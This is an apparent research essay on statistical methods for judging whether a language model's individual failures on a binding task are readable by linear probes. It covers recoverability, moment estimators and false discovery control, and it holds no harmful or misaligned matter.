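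The lower figure is the relevant one, but it describes a family of similar failures, not the original failure. If the model fails on only one redraw in a hundred, there are hardly any similar failures to average over, but retrained probes may still read the original hidden state. It is also possible that every retrained probe reads the original state while most new distractors erase the trace. The results can differ because retraining tests one hidden state, whereas redrawing tests how the model handles a particular list and query.

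### Information about one answer, in bits

A probe can also turn its scores into probabilities. We could then call a failure legible if the probe assigns the correct answer a high probability, which seems to make repetition unnecessary.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use such probabilities to measure how difficult individual examples are for a given kind of model. They call the measure pointwise $\mathcal{V}$-information, or PVI, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the family of permitted models (here, linear probes). They train one model $g'$ on the real inputs and another model $g$ on blank inputs, so that $g$ can learn only how common each answer is. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$,

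$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

In the binding task, $x$ is the hidden state. If the baseline probability is 1/8, the first term is 3 bits. If the probe gives the correct obligation a probability of 0.5, the PVI is $3 - 1 = 2$ bits. If it gives a probability of 0.05, the PVI is $3 - 4.32 \approx -1.3$ bits, so the probe did worse than the baseline on this trial.

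The sign can depend on the baseline. A model trained on blank inputs wouldn't receive the prompt's list of eight obligations, so it would give each of the 25 words in the pool a probability of about 1/25. Against that baseline, a probability of 0.05 gives +0.3 bits. To justify a baseline of 1/8, both models should receive the list of obligations, and only $g'$ should also receive the hidden state. Ethayarajh and colleagues discuss conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information, an extension for such comparisons.

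PVI can also be negative when the prediction is right and positive when it is wrong. With 25 candidates, the correct word might rank first with a probability of only 0.10, for a PVI of −0.3 bits. Or it might have a probability of 0.40 and rank second to a word with 0.45, for a PVI of +1.7 bits.

The average PVI can be positive even when most failures have negative PVI. Suppose the probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on 3 of 10 failures and 0.08 on the other 7. The three have a PVI of 2.85 bits each and the seven have −0.64, so the average is +0.40 bits. If the probe were more confidently wrong on the seven and gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.01, the average would be −1.70 bits. The probe could still be right on the same three failures, for an accuracy of 0.3, well above 1/8.

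Because the probe was fitted to successes as well as failures, the average PVI over the failures can be negative, even though $\mathcal{V}$-information over a whole data distribution can't be. Such an average measures how hard the subset is for a model trained on all the data. As Ethayarajh and colleagues point out, it is not the $\mathcal{V}$-information of the subset.

PVI values may also change when another probe is trained. For BERT, a small language model, on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, PVI values correlated above 0.85 across four random seeds. On a grammar dataset, the correlations between different models were only 0.40 to 0.65. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the lower correlations to a smaller amount of usable information, and expect the correlation to approach zero when there is none. The probe barely beats the baseline on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's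 failures, so the PVI values for individual trials may be mostly noise.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) measures this instability with ambiguity, the share of cases whose probability changes by at least a chosen amount $\delta$ under some almost equally good model. If one probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and a competing one gives it 0.1, that failure is ambiguous for $\delta = 0.4$. Even a stable probability may be poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match how often the probe is right.

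### When the probe finds nothing

A failure that meets none of these criteria may still contain the answer in a form that the probe can't read. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compares what decoders can read with what an intervention can make a model do. Its function vector for a task, such as naming a country's capital, is the average hidden state on prompts that demonstrate the task minus the average on prompts without demonstrations. Adding this vector to the hidden state on a new prompt often makes the model perform the task.

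He tested 12 tasks on 6 models. For each of the 72 combinations, he also applied the model's own output map to its hidden states at every layer, a method called the logit lens. The lens succeeded if, at some layer, the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring ones on more than 10% of examples. In 10 combinations, the function vector worked on more than 10% of examples but the lens failed. The clearest case was naming capitals with Llama-3.1-8B, where the function vector had an accuracy of 0.880 and the lens only 0.056.

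Nadaf then trained small neural networks to read the answer from the hidden states. On the capitals task, the network had the correct token among its top ten on 0.396 of test examples, 0.27 more than a control trained on shuffled labels. Networks succeeded in five of the ten combinations, which is good evidence that the lens had missed information that was there. (The controls were essential. On a task about the colours of objects, the networks scored 0.82 to 0.88, but their controls did at least as well. There are so few colour words that a decoder can list the common ones without using the input.)

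In the other five combinations, every decoder failed although the function vector worked. Nadaf concludes that some hidden states lack decodable information, but grants that a more powerful decoder might find it. Alternatively, the model may store an object's colour in its weights, and later layers may retrieve it only once the function vector has set the task. The decoders read hidden states without the function vector, so successful steering doesn't prove that the answer was already in those states. All these results are averages over tasks, so they don't show what happened on a particular trial.

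The binding probe has a similar limitation because it reads only one layer, at the final position of the prompt. The pairs appear earlier in the prompt, and later layers can still bring in information from those positions. If every retrained probe fails on a trial, the answer is illegible to linear probes at that layer and position, but it may be present elsewhere or in another form.

### Whether a single failure has a probability

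The choice between retraining and redrawing is an instance of an old dispute about probability. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) asks how likely a student, Karl, is to fail a statistics exam. One could use Karl's failure rate on his other exams, other students' failure rate on this exam, or Karl's failure rate if he could take this exam repeatedly. Each can be a reasonable basis for a prediction, but the three rates will usually differ.

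We have the same choices with a failed trial. We can apply many retrained probes to one failure, which is like looking at Karl's other exams, or one probe to many failures, which is like looking at the other students and gives failure-conditioned accuracy. Redrawing the distractor is like having Karl resit the exam. Dawid notes that each attempt might affect Karl's confidence and so his later results, but a model with fixed weights does not have this problem.

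Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A case belongs to many classes, and the event has a different frequency in each. Describing the case in more detail doesn't solve the problem. Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. As we match Sam to others on more characteristics, the class shrinks until it contains only Sam. Similarly, if we fix the model, the prompt and the probe, the class contains only one failure, and the probe's accuracy on it is either 0% or 100%.

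Dawid concludes that individual risk "remains highly problematic at a deep philosophical level" but can still be useful in practice. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that there is a problem to solve. He argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, made up of a simplified description of the case and a rule that turns it into a number. In his view, there is no true probability behind the different methods, so we should choose the one that predicts well on the set of cases we care about. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) adds that although we can't measure an individual probability, we can measure the average over a large class and reject a model that gets it wrong.

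We can choose a criterion without settling this dispute. Sam's death can't be repeated, but a researcher can save a hidden state and apply a thousand probes to it. The resulting frequency is measurable even if it isn't the failure's one true probability. Anyone reporting it has to describe what varied between the probes.

### A definition of recoverability

Let a repetition scheme $S$ be a rule for generating replicates of failure $i$, each consisting of a probe $f$ and a hidden state $h$. If $y_i$ is the correct answer, the recoverability of the failure under $S$ is

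$$r_i(S) = \Pr_{(f,h)\sim S}\big(f(h) = y_i\big)$$

Under the retraining scheme, the model's run stays fixed, and each replicate chooses the layer again and trains a new probe on fresh trials. Under the redrawing scheme, the probe stays fixed and the prompt changes, and a redraw counts only if the model fails again. Unless stated otherwise, $r_i$ means recoverability under retraining, because that scheme keeps the original error.

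A failure is legible under a scheme if $r_i(S)$ is above a stated threshold and the probes predict $y_i$ much less often when the query is about another entity in the same list. The second condition rules out probes that are right only through a shared bias. One half is a natural threshold if legible means that probes are usually right. A failure with $r_i = 0.4$ is then not legible, even if its hidden state clearly contains information about the answer, because a newly trained probe would be wrong more often than right.

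## How many failures are legible: what one average leaves open

Suppose a probe is right on 30% of a model's failures, and guessing among the eight listed answers would be right on 12.5%. This is typical of the binding experiment, where Ravulapalli and colleagues report a median of 29% across models. A failure's recoverability is the chance that a newly trained probe would be right on it. The 30% estimates the average recoverability, but it doesn't show how recoverability varies from failure to failure.

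An average accuracy of 0.30 could come from any of three populations of failures. In a uniform population, every failure has a recoverability of exactly 0.30. In an all-or-nothing population, every probe reads the same 30% of the failures correctly and no probe reads the other 70%. In a guessing population, every new probe reads the same 20% correctly and guesses on the rest with a 0.125 chance of being right, so the average is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.30.

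If legible means a recoverability of at least one half, then 20% of the failures are legible in the guessing population, none in the uniform one and 30% in the all-or-nothing one, assuming those failures also pass the query-swap check. A bigger test fold would estimate average accuracy more precisely, but it wouldn't distinguish the three populations. In all three, a probe has a 0.30 chance of being right on a randomly drawn failure, so as long as the failures are independent, the number of correct readings follows the same distribution.

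Psychologists ran into the same problem with learning curves. If you average a group of animals' responses trial by trial, the curve usually climbs smoothly. Each animal might be improving gradually, or each might switch abruptly from not responding to responding, in which case the curve only shows how many have switched so far. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites the psychologist Estes's warning that a mean curve can arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. *Slow or sudden*, a review for neuroscientists, traces the worry to the 1930s and argues that group averages hide how quickly many animals go from naive to expert. In human memory research, people's recall of a repeated list improves gradually on average, but *Revisiting Hebb* cautions that this doesn't guarantee gradual learning in any one person.

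Individual records from standard conditioning experiments with pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice often show an abrupt, step-like rise. But when Harris fitted a curve to each rat's responses separately, as Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) had suggested, responding often started late and then increased relatively gradually. The smooth average was compatible with either an abrupt or a gradual rise in individual animals, so researchers had to look at many trials from each animal to tell which had occurred. But a failure in a probing experiment normally comes with a single reading.

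### Bounds on the share

The average does set some limits. Let $a$ be the average recoverability, $b$ the baseline and $q$ the share of failures whose recoverability is above $b$. Those failures have a recoverability of at most 1, and the others at most $b$, so

$$a \le q + (1-q)\,b \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \ge \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

With $a = 0.30$ and $b = 0.125$, this gives 0.175/0.875 = 0.20. At least a fifth of the failures are above the baseline, and all of them may be, as in the uniform population.

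The same formula is the usual correction for guessing on a multiple-choice test. The result, 20%, is the share of failures on which the model "really had" the answer only if, on each failure, probes either always read the answer correctly or do no better than chance. Otherwise, 20% is a minimum of that share.

The average instead sets a maximum on the share $s$ of failures with a recoverability of at least one half. These failures contribute at least $0.5s$ to the average, so $0.5s \le 0.30$ and $s$ is at most 60%. The share reaches 60% only if those failures all have a recoverability of exactly 0.5 and the rest have zero. The minimum is 0%, again because of the uniform population.

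The minimum rises above zero only when the average itself exceeds one half. In that case $a \le s + 0.5(1-s)$, so $s \ge 2a - 1$. Four of the fourteen models in the binding experiment qualify:

| Model | Failure-conditioned accuracy | Minimum share with recoverability of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.653 | 31% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.639 | 28% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.529 | 6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.519 | 4% |

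After allowing for sampling error, the minimum share of legible failures could be zero for Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-2-7B, because their 95% intervals, with the three seeds pooled, extend below one half. The intervals for OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B go down to about 0.60 and 0.59, which still leaves a minimum of about 19%. OPT-1.3B's seeds vary somewhat more than chance would predict, but even its lowest seed, 0.574, would give a minimum of 15%. For the other ten models, the reported averages are compatible with no legible failures.

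### The price of a floor

The 60% maximum relies on the remaining failures having a recoverability of zero, which may seem perverse. Surely a probe with nothing to go on would at least guess? If no failure falls below the baseline, the remaining failures contribute at least $0.125(1-s)$, and

$$0.5s + 0.125(1-s) \le 0.30 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \le \frac{0.175}{0.375} \approx 0.47$$

The assumption lowers the maximum by 13 percentage points. It also rules out the all-or-nothing population, which I don't think is far-fetched enough to exclude without justification.

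A probe does worse than guessing when the hidden state strongly indicates a wrong answer. If the state looks like the one the model would produce for a different entity, most newly trained probes will predict that entity's obligation, and the failure's recoverability will be close to zero. We should expect this on failures in particular, because something has already made the model's own output wrong.

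The binding results are direct evidence against treating the 0.125 baseline as a floor for individual failures. The averages for Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-0.5B are too far below the baseline for sampling error to explain easily, and an average can be below it only if some failures are.

A more cautious floor is 0.04, the score for guessing from the whole pool of words. The maximum is then 0.26/0.46, or 57%, hardly better than with no floor. The correction for guessing also rises from 20% to 27%. Both numbers therefore depend on what a probe does when it has no information, which we can't tell from the average.

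### Prevalence in brain imaging

The floor is a safer assumption in some settings. In brain imaging, researchers often train a classifier on one person's scans to tell which of two conditions the person was in, such as which kind of picture they were looking at. They repeat this for each person, then use a t-test to check whether the average accuracy is above 50%. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015) argue in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging* that researchers routinely read too much into the result.

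Allefeld and colleagues argue that a classifier's true accuracy on a person's scans can't be below 50%, although noise can push measured accuracy lower. True accuracy is exactly 50% if the two conditions produce the same brain activity, and higher if the activity differs in any direction. The average true accuracy can therefore be 50% only if everyone is at exactly 50%. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that *some* people's scans carry the information, but not that a typical person's do. In simulations, the t-test often came out significant when only a small minority had any effect, and greater variation between people made a significant result more likely.

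The average margin in the binding experiment has the same structure, with models in place of people, so it doesn't by itself show that a typical model has readable failures. The results for individual models are better evidence for that.

Allefeld and colleagues propose estimating the prevalence $\gamma$, the share of people who have the effect. Their method uses the lowest accuracy $m$ among the $N$ people tested. Let $p(m)$ be the probability that someone without the effect scores at least $m$ by chance. Someone with the effect scores at least $m$ with a probability of at most 1. A randomly chosen person therefore does so with a probability of at most $(1-\gamma)\,p(m) + \gamma$, and for all $N$ people the probability is at most

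$$\big[(1-\gamma)\,p(m) + \gamma\big]^N$$

The largest $\gamma$ for which this stays at or below 5% is a lower bound on the prevalence, with 95% confidence. They applied the method to twelve people who looked at objects from four categories. With twelve people, the bound can't exceed $0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78$ even if the data are perfect, and the limited number of random relabellings they used to compute $p(m)$ lowered the maximum to 0.701. About half of the brain locations with any detectable information reached that maximum. They suggest calling an effect typical if most people have it, as was the case at those locations.

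This method doesn't carry over to single failures. It uses the lowest score, so one failure that every probe misclassifies would reduce the bound to zero. It also assumes that true accuracy can't be below chance. The researchers note an exception for classifiers trained on one pair of conditions and tested on another, and a probe trained on all trials but scored only on the failures may have the same problem. But we still need to make the method's change of target, from the mean accuracy to the share of failures that are legible.

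### Reading each failure twice

Now suppose two independently trained probes read each failure. On a failure with recoverability $r$, both are right with probability $r^2$. The share of failures on which both are right therefore estimates the average of $r^2$, which differs between the three populations:

| Population | Legible | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing (20% always read, 80% guessed) | 20% | 21% | 18% | 61% |
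| Uniform (all at 0.30) | 0% | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| All-or-nothing (30% always read, 70% never) | 30% | 30% | 0% | 70% |

With 100 failures, the expected number that both probes read correctly is 21, 9 or 30, with standard errors of about 4, 3 and 5. These counts separate the uniform population from the others fairly well. The all-or-nothing population is even easier to recognise, since its two probes are always both right or both wrong.

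For two of the populations, the exact averages of $r$ and $r^2$ would determine the whole distribution of recoverability. When $r$ averages 0.30, the average of $r^2$ must lie between $0.30^2 = 0.09$ and, because $r^2 \le r$, 0.30. It equals 0.09 only if recoverability doesn't vary, and 0.30 only if every recoverability is 0 or 1.

The guessing population is harder. Its averages of 0.30 and 0.2125 also fit a population in which 52.5% of failures have a recoverability of 0, 35% have 0.5 and 12.5% have 1. If the middle group just reaches the threshold, 47.5% of the failures are legible. If it falls just short, 12.5% are. Nothing outside this range is possible, because for every $r$ between 0 and 1

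$$2r^2 - r \;\le\; \mathbf{1}[r \ge 0.5] \;\le\; 3r - 2r^2$$

where the middle term is 1 if the failure reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the failures gives a minimum of 0.425 − 0.30 = 0.125 and a maximum of 0.90 − 0.425 = 0.475. So a second reading narrows the possible share from 0–60% to 12.5–47.5%, without assuming a floor.

A third reading would distinguish even these two populations, because all three probes would be right on 20.2% of failures in the guessing population and 16.9% in the alternative. The exact averages of $r$, $r^2$ and $r^3$ identify the guessing population uniquely. The expression $(r - 0.125)^2(1-r)$ is never negative, and its average depends only on those three averages. For the guessing population its average is zero, so any population with the same three averages must also consist only of failures at 0.125 and 1, in the same proportions.

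### The limit set by the number of readings

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) work out the general case with coins in *Learning Populations of Parameters*. They consider $n$ coins, each with its own unknown chance of landing heads, and ask how well one can recover the collection of chances after tossing each coin $t$ times. Here, the coins are failures, the tosses are independently trained probes, and heads is a correct reading.

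If $P$ is the distribution of recoverability, the probability that exactly $k$ of $t$ probes are right on a randomly drawn failure is

$$\binom{t}{k}\int_0^1 r^k(1-r)^{t-k}\,dP(r)$$

The expression inside the integral, when multiplied out, contains no power of $r$ higher than $r^t$. The probabilities therefore depend only on the averages of $r, r^2, \dots, r^t$, the first $t$ moments of $P$. Two populations that share these moments give the same probabilities, so collecting more failures can't distinguish them. With one reading per failure, we can learn only the first moment, which is the average we started with.

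Tian and colleagues measure how far off an estimate can be with the earth mover's distance (also called the Wasserstein distance), the smallest average change in recoverability that would turn one population into another. Turning the guessing population into the uniform one requires moving 80% of failures from 0.125 to 0.30 and 20% from 1 to 0.30, so the distance is 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.28.

For every $t$, there are two populations with the same first $t$ moments that are more than $1/(2t)$ apart. An estimator can't distinguish them from the data, so its worst-case expected error is more than $1/(4t)$. Tian and colleagues' estimator has an error of at most $\pi/t$, plus a term that disappears as the number of failures grows. With ten readings per failure ($t = 10$) and unlimited failures, the worst-case error therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.31. Both limits shrink in proportion to $1/t$.

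The extra term can be large because it contains a factor of $3^t$. With three readings per failure and 95% confidence, the guarantee would need about nine million failures to bring this term below 0.1. Actual performance seems to be far better than the guarantee. In one test, an estimate of how the chance of a late departure varied across 25,156 airline flights, using at most ten records per flight, closely matched the distribution from the full data, which had at least 50 records per flight.

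A small distance still doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the legible share. Raising every failure's recoverability from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the population a distance of only 0.02, but it changes the legible share from none to all. Anyone who reports a legible share should check how much it changes when the threshold moves a little.

### From counts to a distribution

If each failure's share of correct readings is taken as its recoverability, the estimated distribution is badly wrong when readings are few. Suppose four probes read each failure in the uniform population. By chance alone, at least two are right on 35% of the failures, so a histogram would make about a third of them look legible when none are. The method's error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$.

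The moment estimator avoids the problem by never estimating the recoverability of any one failure. It works as follows:

1. For each failure $i$, count the number $X_i$ of the $t$ probes that are right.
2. For each $k$ from 1 to $t$, estimate the average of $r^k$ by

$$\hat\beta_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{X_i}{k}\Big/\binom{t}{k}$$

3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into a fine grid and assign a share of the failures to each grid point, so that the shares are non-negative, add up to 1 and have moments as close as possible to the estimates.

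The ratio in step 2 is the share of groups of $k$ probes in which all are right on a given failure, and any such group is all right with probability $r^k$. If three of four probes are right on some failure, that failure contributes 3/4 to the first moment, 3/6 to the second, 1/4 to the third and nothing to the fourth. Minimising the sum of absolute differences makes step 3 a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Tian and colleagues recommend giving less weight to the moments that the data determine less precisely, which tend to be the higher ones.

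They also used the estimator to test whether the chance of a male puppy varies between dog litters. Using records from the Norwegian Kennel Club, they estimated the first two moments as 0.497 and 0.249. These were indistinguishable from 0.5 and 0.25, the values expected if every litter has a chance of one half, so the litters look like our uniform population. The overall share of males could not have shown this, because it would be about one half even if litters differed, as long as the differences balanced out.

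Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, analyse an alternative that skips the moments. If $n_s$ is the number of failures on which exactly $s$ of the $t$ probes are right, the estimator picks the distribution that makes these counts most probable:

$$\hat P = \arg\max_{Q}\ \sum_{s=0}^{t} n_s \log \int_0^1 \binom{t}{s} r^s(1-r)^{t-s}\,dQ(r)$$

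With few readings per failure ($t$), the likelihood estimator's error shrinks at the same $1/t$ rate as the moment estimator's. Once $t$ grows faster than the logarithm of the number of failures ($n$), the higher moments become too noisy and the moment estimator breaks down. The likelihood estimator keeps improving and requires no tuning. Musco, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications*, later raised the upper limit on $t$ for which this improvement is proven from roughly $n^{2/9}$ to $n^{1/4}$.

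They also point out that even unlimited tosses per coin can't reduce the worst-case error below the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If a test fold holds 63 failures and 20% of all such failures are legible, the share in the fold has a standard error of 5 percentage points even when we know every recoverability exactly. Training more probes doesn't help with that. (If one only wants to know about those 63 failures, there is no such error.)

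Neither estimator removes the limit on identification. Vinayak and colleagues note that the best-fitting set of expected counts is unique, but many distributions may produce it. The software returns only one of them, and a plot of it can look more definite than it is. It seems better to report the smallest and largest legible shares among all distributions that fit the data about equally well.

### Independent readings from a probe

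All of this assumes that the readings for a given failure are independent, so under the retraining scheme no two probes may share any trials. It also requires more than one reading per failure, which the published binding experiment doesn't seem to provide.

It has three seeds for each model, but each failure gets only one reading, because a new seed brings new trials and so the failures in each seed's test fold are different prompts. Ravulapalli and colleagues say that the seeds in their later repair experiment resampled both the trials and the split into folds, and they treat trials as nested within seeds throughout. Averaging the seeds improves the estimate of $a$ but provides no information about the average of $r^2$. We'd expect about the same spread between seeds whether a model's failures were all equally readable or split into perfectly readable and completely unreadable ones.

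Retraining on the same data has the opposite defect because it makes the readings agree too much. The binding probes are logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights. This kind of regression has a single best solution for a given dataset, so retraining with a different random seed gives essentially the same probe. The two "replicates" would both be right on 30% of failures in all three populations, which is what we'd expect from real replicates in an all-or-nothing population.

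Partly shared data causes a milder version of this. Let $r_i(D)$ be the probability that a probe is right on failure $i$ when its training data come from a common set $D$, for instance by resampling the same 400 trials. The probability that two such probes are both right is, on average over the possible sets $D$,

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[r_i(D)^2\big] = r_i^2 + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(r_i(D)\big)$$

The second term is variation due to which set happened to be drawn, and the estimators would count it as real variation between failures. Suppose every failure has a recoverability of 0.30. For each failure, half of the possible sets give probes that are right 60% of the time, and the other half give probes that are never right. Two probes from the same set are then both right on 18% of failures, compared with 9% for independent probes. Someone who treated the two probes as independent would conclude that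 some failures are much more readable than others, although all have the same recoverability.

Changing the model doesn't produce a replicate either. Ravulapalli and Chadha distinguish a frozen probe, which they fit once and apply unchanged, from one they refit at each checkpoint of the model's training. A probe refit at another checkpoint reads a hidden state computed with different weights, and the model may no longer fail on that prompt.

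Results for different failures are also dependent, because in practice a researcher would apply the same few probes to every failure. A poor probe is poor on many failures, so 100 failures read by the same two probes provide less information than 100 failures that each have their own pair. The estimated moments are still right on average, but the standard errors above are too small. Using more probes reduces the problem, and resampling whole probes shows how large it is.

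This is easy to do for the binding task. The original protocol fits each final probe on 400 trials, so ten independent probes need 4,000 new trials per model, plus one saved hidden state per layer for each failure. A fixed set of factual questions is harder to use. Researchers can split it into separate parts and train one probe on each, which makes the readings independent. But each probe then learns from fewer examples and probably reads less well, so they measure only what a weaker probe can recover.

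## Testing which failures are legible

Several independent readings of each failure can show that at least a fifth of the failures are legible, but not which ones. A researcher can subtract the expected number of lucky guesses from a total, but can't tell which entries on a list were lucky guesses. Identifying a particular legible failure therefore takes more evidence than estimating how many there are.

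### The evidence from a few readings

Suppose a probe names the correct obligation on one failure in the binding task. A random guess among the eight listed obligations would be correct with probability 1/8, so the p-value (the probability that guessing would do at least this well) is 0.125. No single reading can give a smaller p-value, so one reading can't meet even the conventional cutoff of 0.05.

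With 100 failures to test, a cutoff of 0.05 is too lenient, because guessing could put several failures below it. The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005 and keeps the probability of making even one false claim to at most 5%.

| Correct readings | p-value under guessing |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.125 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.016 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0020 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.0071 |
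| 4 of 4 | 0.0002 |

So at least four probes have to read the failure, and if only four do, all four must be correct. If ten read it, at least seven must be correct, because six just misses the threshold, at 0.00051.

Even then, the researcher has only shown that probes do better than guessing on that failure. With enough probes, every failure in the uniform population, where all have a recoverability of 0.30, would pass this test, although none is legible. To show that recoverability is above one half, the researcher has to compare the readings with a fair coin. The smallest result that meets the Bonferroni cutoff is then eleven correct readings out of eleven, since $0.5^{11} \approx 0.0005$. Failures near the threshold need far more probes. An 80% chance of telling a recoverability of 0.6 from 0.5 requires about 150, even when testing only one failure at the 0.05 level.

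Requiring every probe to be right becomes a stricter test as the number of probes grows. A failure with a recoverability of 0.9 passes eleven out of eleven 31% of the time. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, document a similar problem with labels for individual maths problems. They called a problem hard if Qwen2.5-0.5B solved it at most 10% of the time. They then evaluated the same model twice and measured agreement as the number of problems labelled hard both times divided by the number labelled hard at least once. Agreement was 0.877 when they pooled 128 answers per problem, but 0.791 when they split the same answers into four blocks and required all four to give the label. They predicted agreement of 0.63 with 8 answers per problem and 0.73 with 16, and projected that 0.90 would take 242. The required number depends on how many problems lie near the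 threshold, so it doesn't carry over to probes, but pooling the readings seems better there too than requiring every probe to be right.

### Accepting a few false discoveries

Someone who wants a list of promising failures to study further may not mind a few mistakes. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false entries on such a list (an empty list counts as zero). The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate at or below a chosen level $q$:

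1. Sort the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $kq/n$.
3. List the $k$ failures with the smallest p-values.

The cutoff loosens as more failures look readable. Among 100 failures from the guessing population, every probe reads the same 20 correctly and guesses on the other 80, so two probes are both right on about 21, including one or so by luck. Each of the 21 has a p-value of 0.016, and with $q = 0.10$ the cutoff for $k = 21$ is 0.021, so all of them go on the list. Two readings are therefore enough, compared with four under Bonferroni. One reading is not enough, because a single probe is right on about 30 failures with a p-value of 0.125 each, and the cutoff for $k = 30$ is 0.03.

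This guarantee applies to the list as a whole, and a particular entry can be much less trustworthy than the average. Suppose four probes read each failure and $q = 0.05$. The 20 readable failures get four correct readings each, and a guessed failure might get three. Its p-value of 0.0071 is below the cutoff of 0.0105 for $k = 21$, so it is included in the list. But probes never misread a readable failure in this population, so this entry is certainly a guess. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) makes the same point about lists of genes, where the false discovery rate is higher at the edge of the list than on average.

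The procedure's guarantee also doesn't cover every kind of dependence between p-values, and applying the same two probes to all 100 failures makes the p-values dependent. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called eBH, whose guarantee holds under any dependence. It replaces p-values with e-values, which are nonnegative scores that average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the money a gambler has after starting with \$1 and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds. A gambler who stakes everything on each probe being right has \$8 after one correct reading, \$64 after two and nothing after a mistake. With $q = 0.10$, eBH lists 21 of 100 failures if each of the 21 has an e-value of at least $100/(21 \times 0.10) \approx 48$, so two correct readings are again enough. The readings of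 any one failure still have to be independent.

### Comparing BERT models example by example

*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) develops a method for the same problem with whole models instead of probes, to test whether larger BERT models do better on every example or only on average. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, one BERT-Large model got 4.5% of examples wrong that one BERT-Base model got right, and the reverse happened on 7%. But two BERT-Base models that differed only in their finetuning seed (which sets the randomness in the last stage of training) disagreed on about 8% of examples, even though their overall accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. Comparing one model of each size is therefore weak evidence about any particular example.

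*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) found similar instability in RoBERTa-large, a model of the same type. On a task about word meanings, its average accuracy was 68.4%, and two finetuning runs with different seeds gave different predictions on 21% of examples. Both runs were right on 58% of examples, compared with the 47% expected if every example were equally likely to be answered correctly, so the model gets some examples right more reliably than others.

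To average out this noise, Zhong and colleagues pretrained ten models of each size from scratch and finetuned each one five times. They define a model size's instance accuracy on an example as the probability that a newly trained model of that size gets it right, which is the same as recoverability but with a language model in place of the probe.

Even with 50 models per size, the smaller size will look better on some examples by chance. To estimate how often, they split the models into two mixed groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones. The groups have the same make-up, so any difference between them is noise. They then chose a margin $t$ and calculated

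$$\text{share where small beats large by } t \;-\; \text{share where group A beats group B by } t$$

On average, this difference is no more than the true share of examples on which the larger size is worse. When the larger size is at least as good on an example, a lead of $t$ is at least as likely between the mixed groups as in the real comparison. The expected number of such leads between the mixed groups is therefore at least the expected number of false discoveries.

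The calculation requires independent models, and finetuning runs that start from the same pretrained model are not independent. Zhong and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a small model has a 10% chance of a perfect pretraining and otherwise always fails, while the large model is right in 20% of finetuning runs. The large model is better on average, but with two pretrainings of each size, the small model's accuracy is 0.8 higher with probability 1%, and the mixed groups never show such a lead. To avoid this dependence, they combined the five runs from each pretrained model into one prediction, which left ten independent models per size. Their bound for BERT-Mini against BERT-Large fell from 6% to about 4%.

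The 4% comes from a margin of 0.4. BERT-Mini led by at least that much on 4.22% of examples, and the mixed groups differed by that much on 0.35%, so up to about 8% of the examples listed at this margin may be false discoveries. A margin of 0.9 shrinks the list to 0.91% of examples, but the mixed groups almost never differ by that much, so nearly all of the entries should be genuine. A moderate margin is best for estimating how many such examples exist, and a strict one is better for identifying them. When Zhong and colleagues checked the shorter list by hand, they judged 66% of the labels clearly correct, compared with 86% for other examples, which suggests that bad labels explain some of the cases but not all.

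They also tested each example for significance and then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With ten pretrained models per size, this gave a lower bound of 1.9%, compared with 4.0% for their own method. With two per size, the significance tests found nothing, while their own method still gave 1.9%. The p-value can't fall below 1/6 with only four models in total, and a single probe reading presents the same difficulty.

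### Adapting the method to probes

A version for the binding task could compare readings of the original query with readings of a different query about the same list:

1. For each failure, save the hidden states from the original query and from queries about the other seven entities.
2. Train 20 probes, each on its own fresh trials and with its own choice of layer. Ten of them read the state from the original query. Each of the other ten reads the state for a randomly chosen other entity.
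3. Count a reading as a hit if it names the original entity's obligation. Subtract the second ten's share of hits from the first ten's.
4. Divide the 20 probes into two mixed groups, each with five of either kind, and calculate the difference between the groups in the same way.
5. Choose a margin $t$ in advance. From the share of failures on which the difference in step 3 is at least $t$, subtract the share on which the difference in step 4 is.

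On average, the result is a lower bound on the share of failures where probes name the correct obligation more often for the right query than for another query. This comparison cancels out a shared bias toward the last obligation on the list. At 400 trials per probe, the procedure takes 8,000 training trials per model. The margin should be fixed in advance because choosing the best margin afterwards inflates the bound, by up to about 10% of its value in Zhong and colleagues' estimate.

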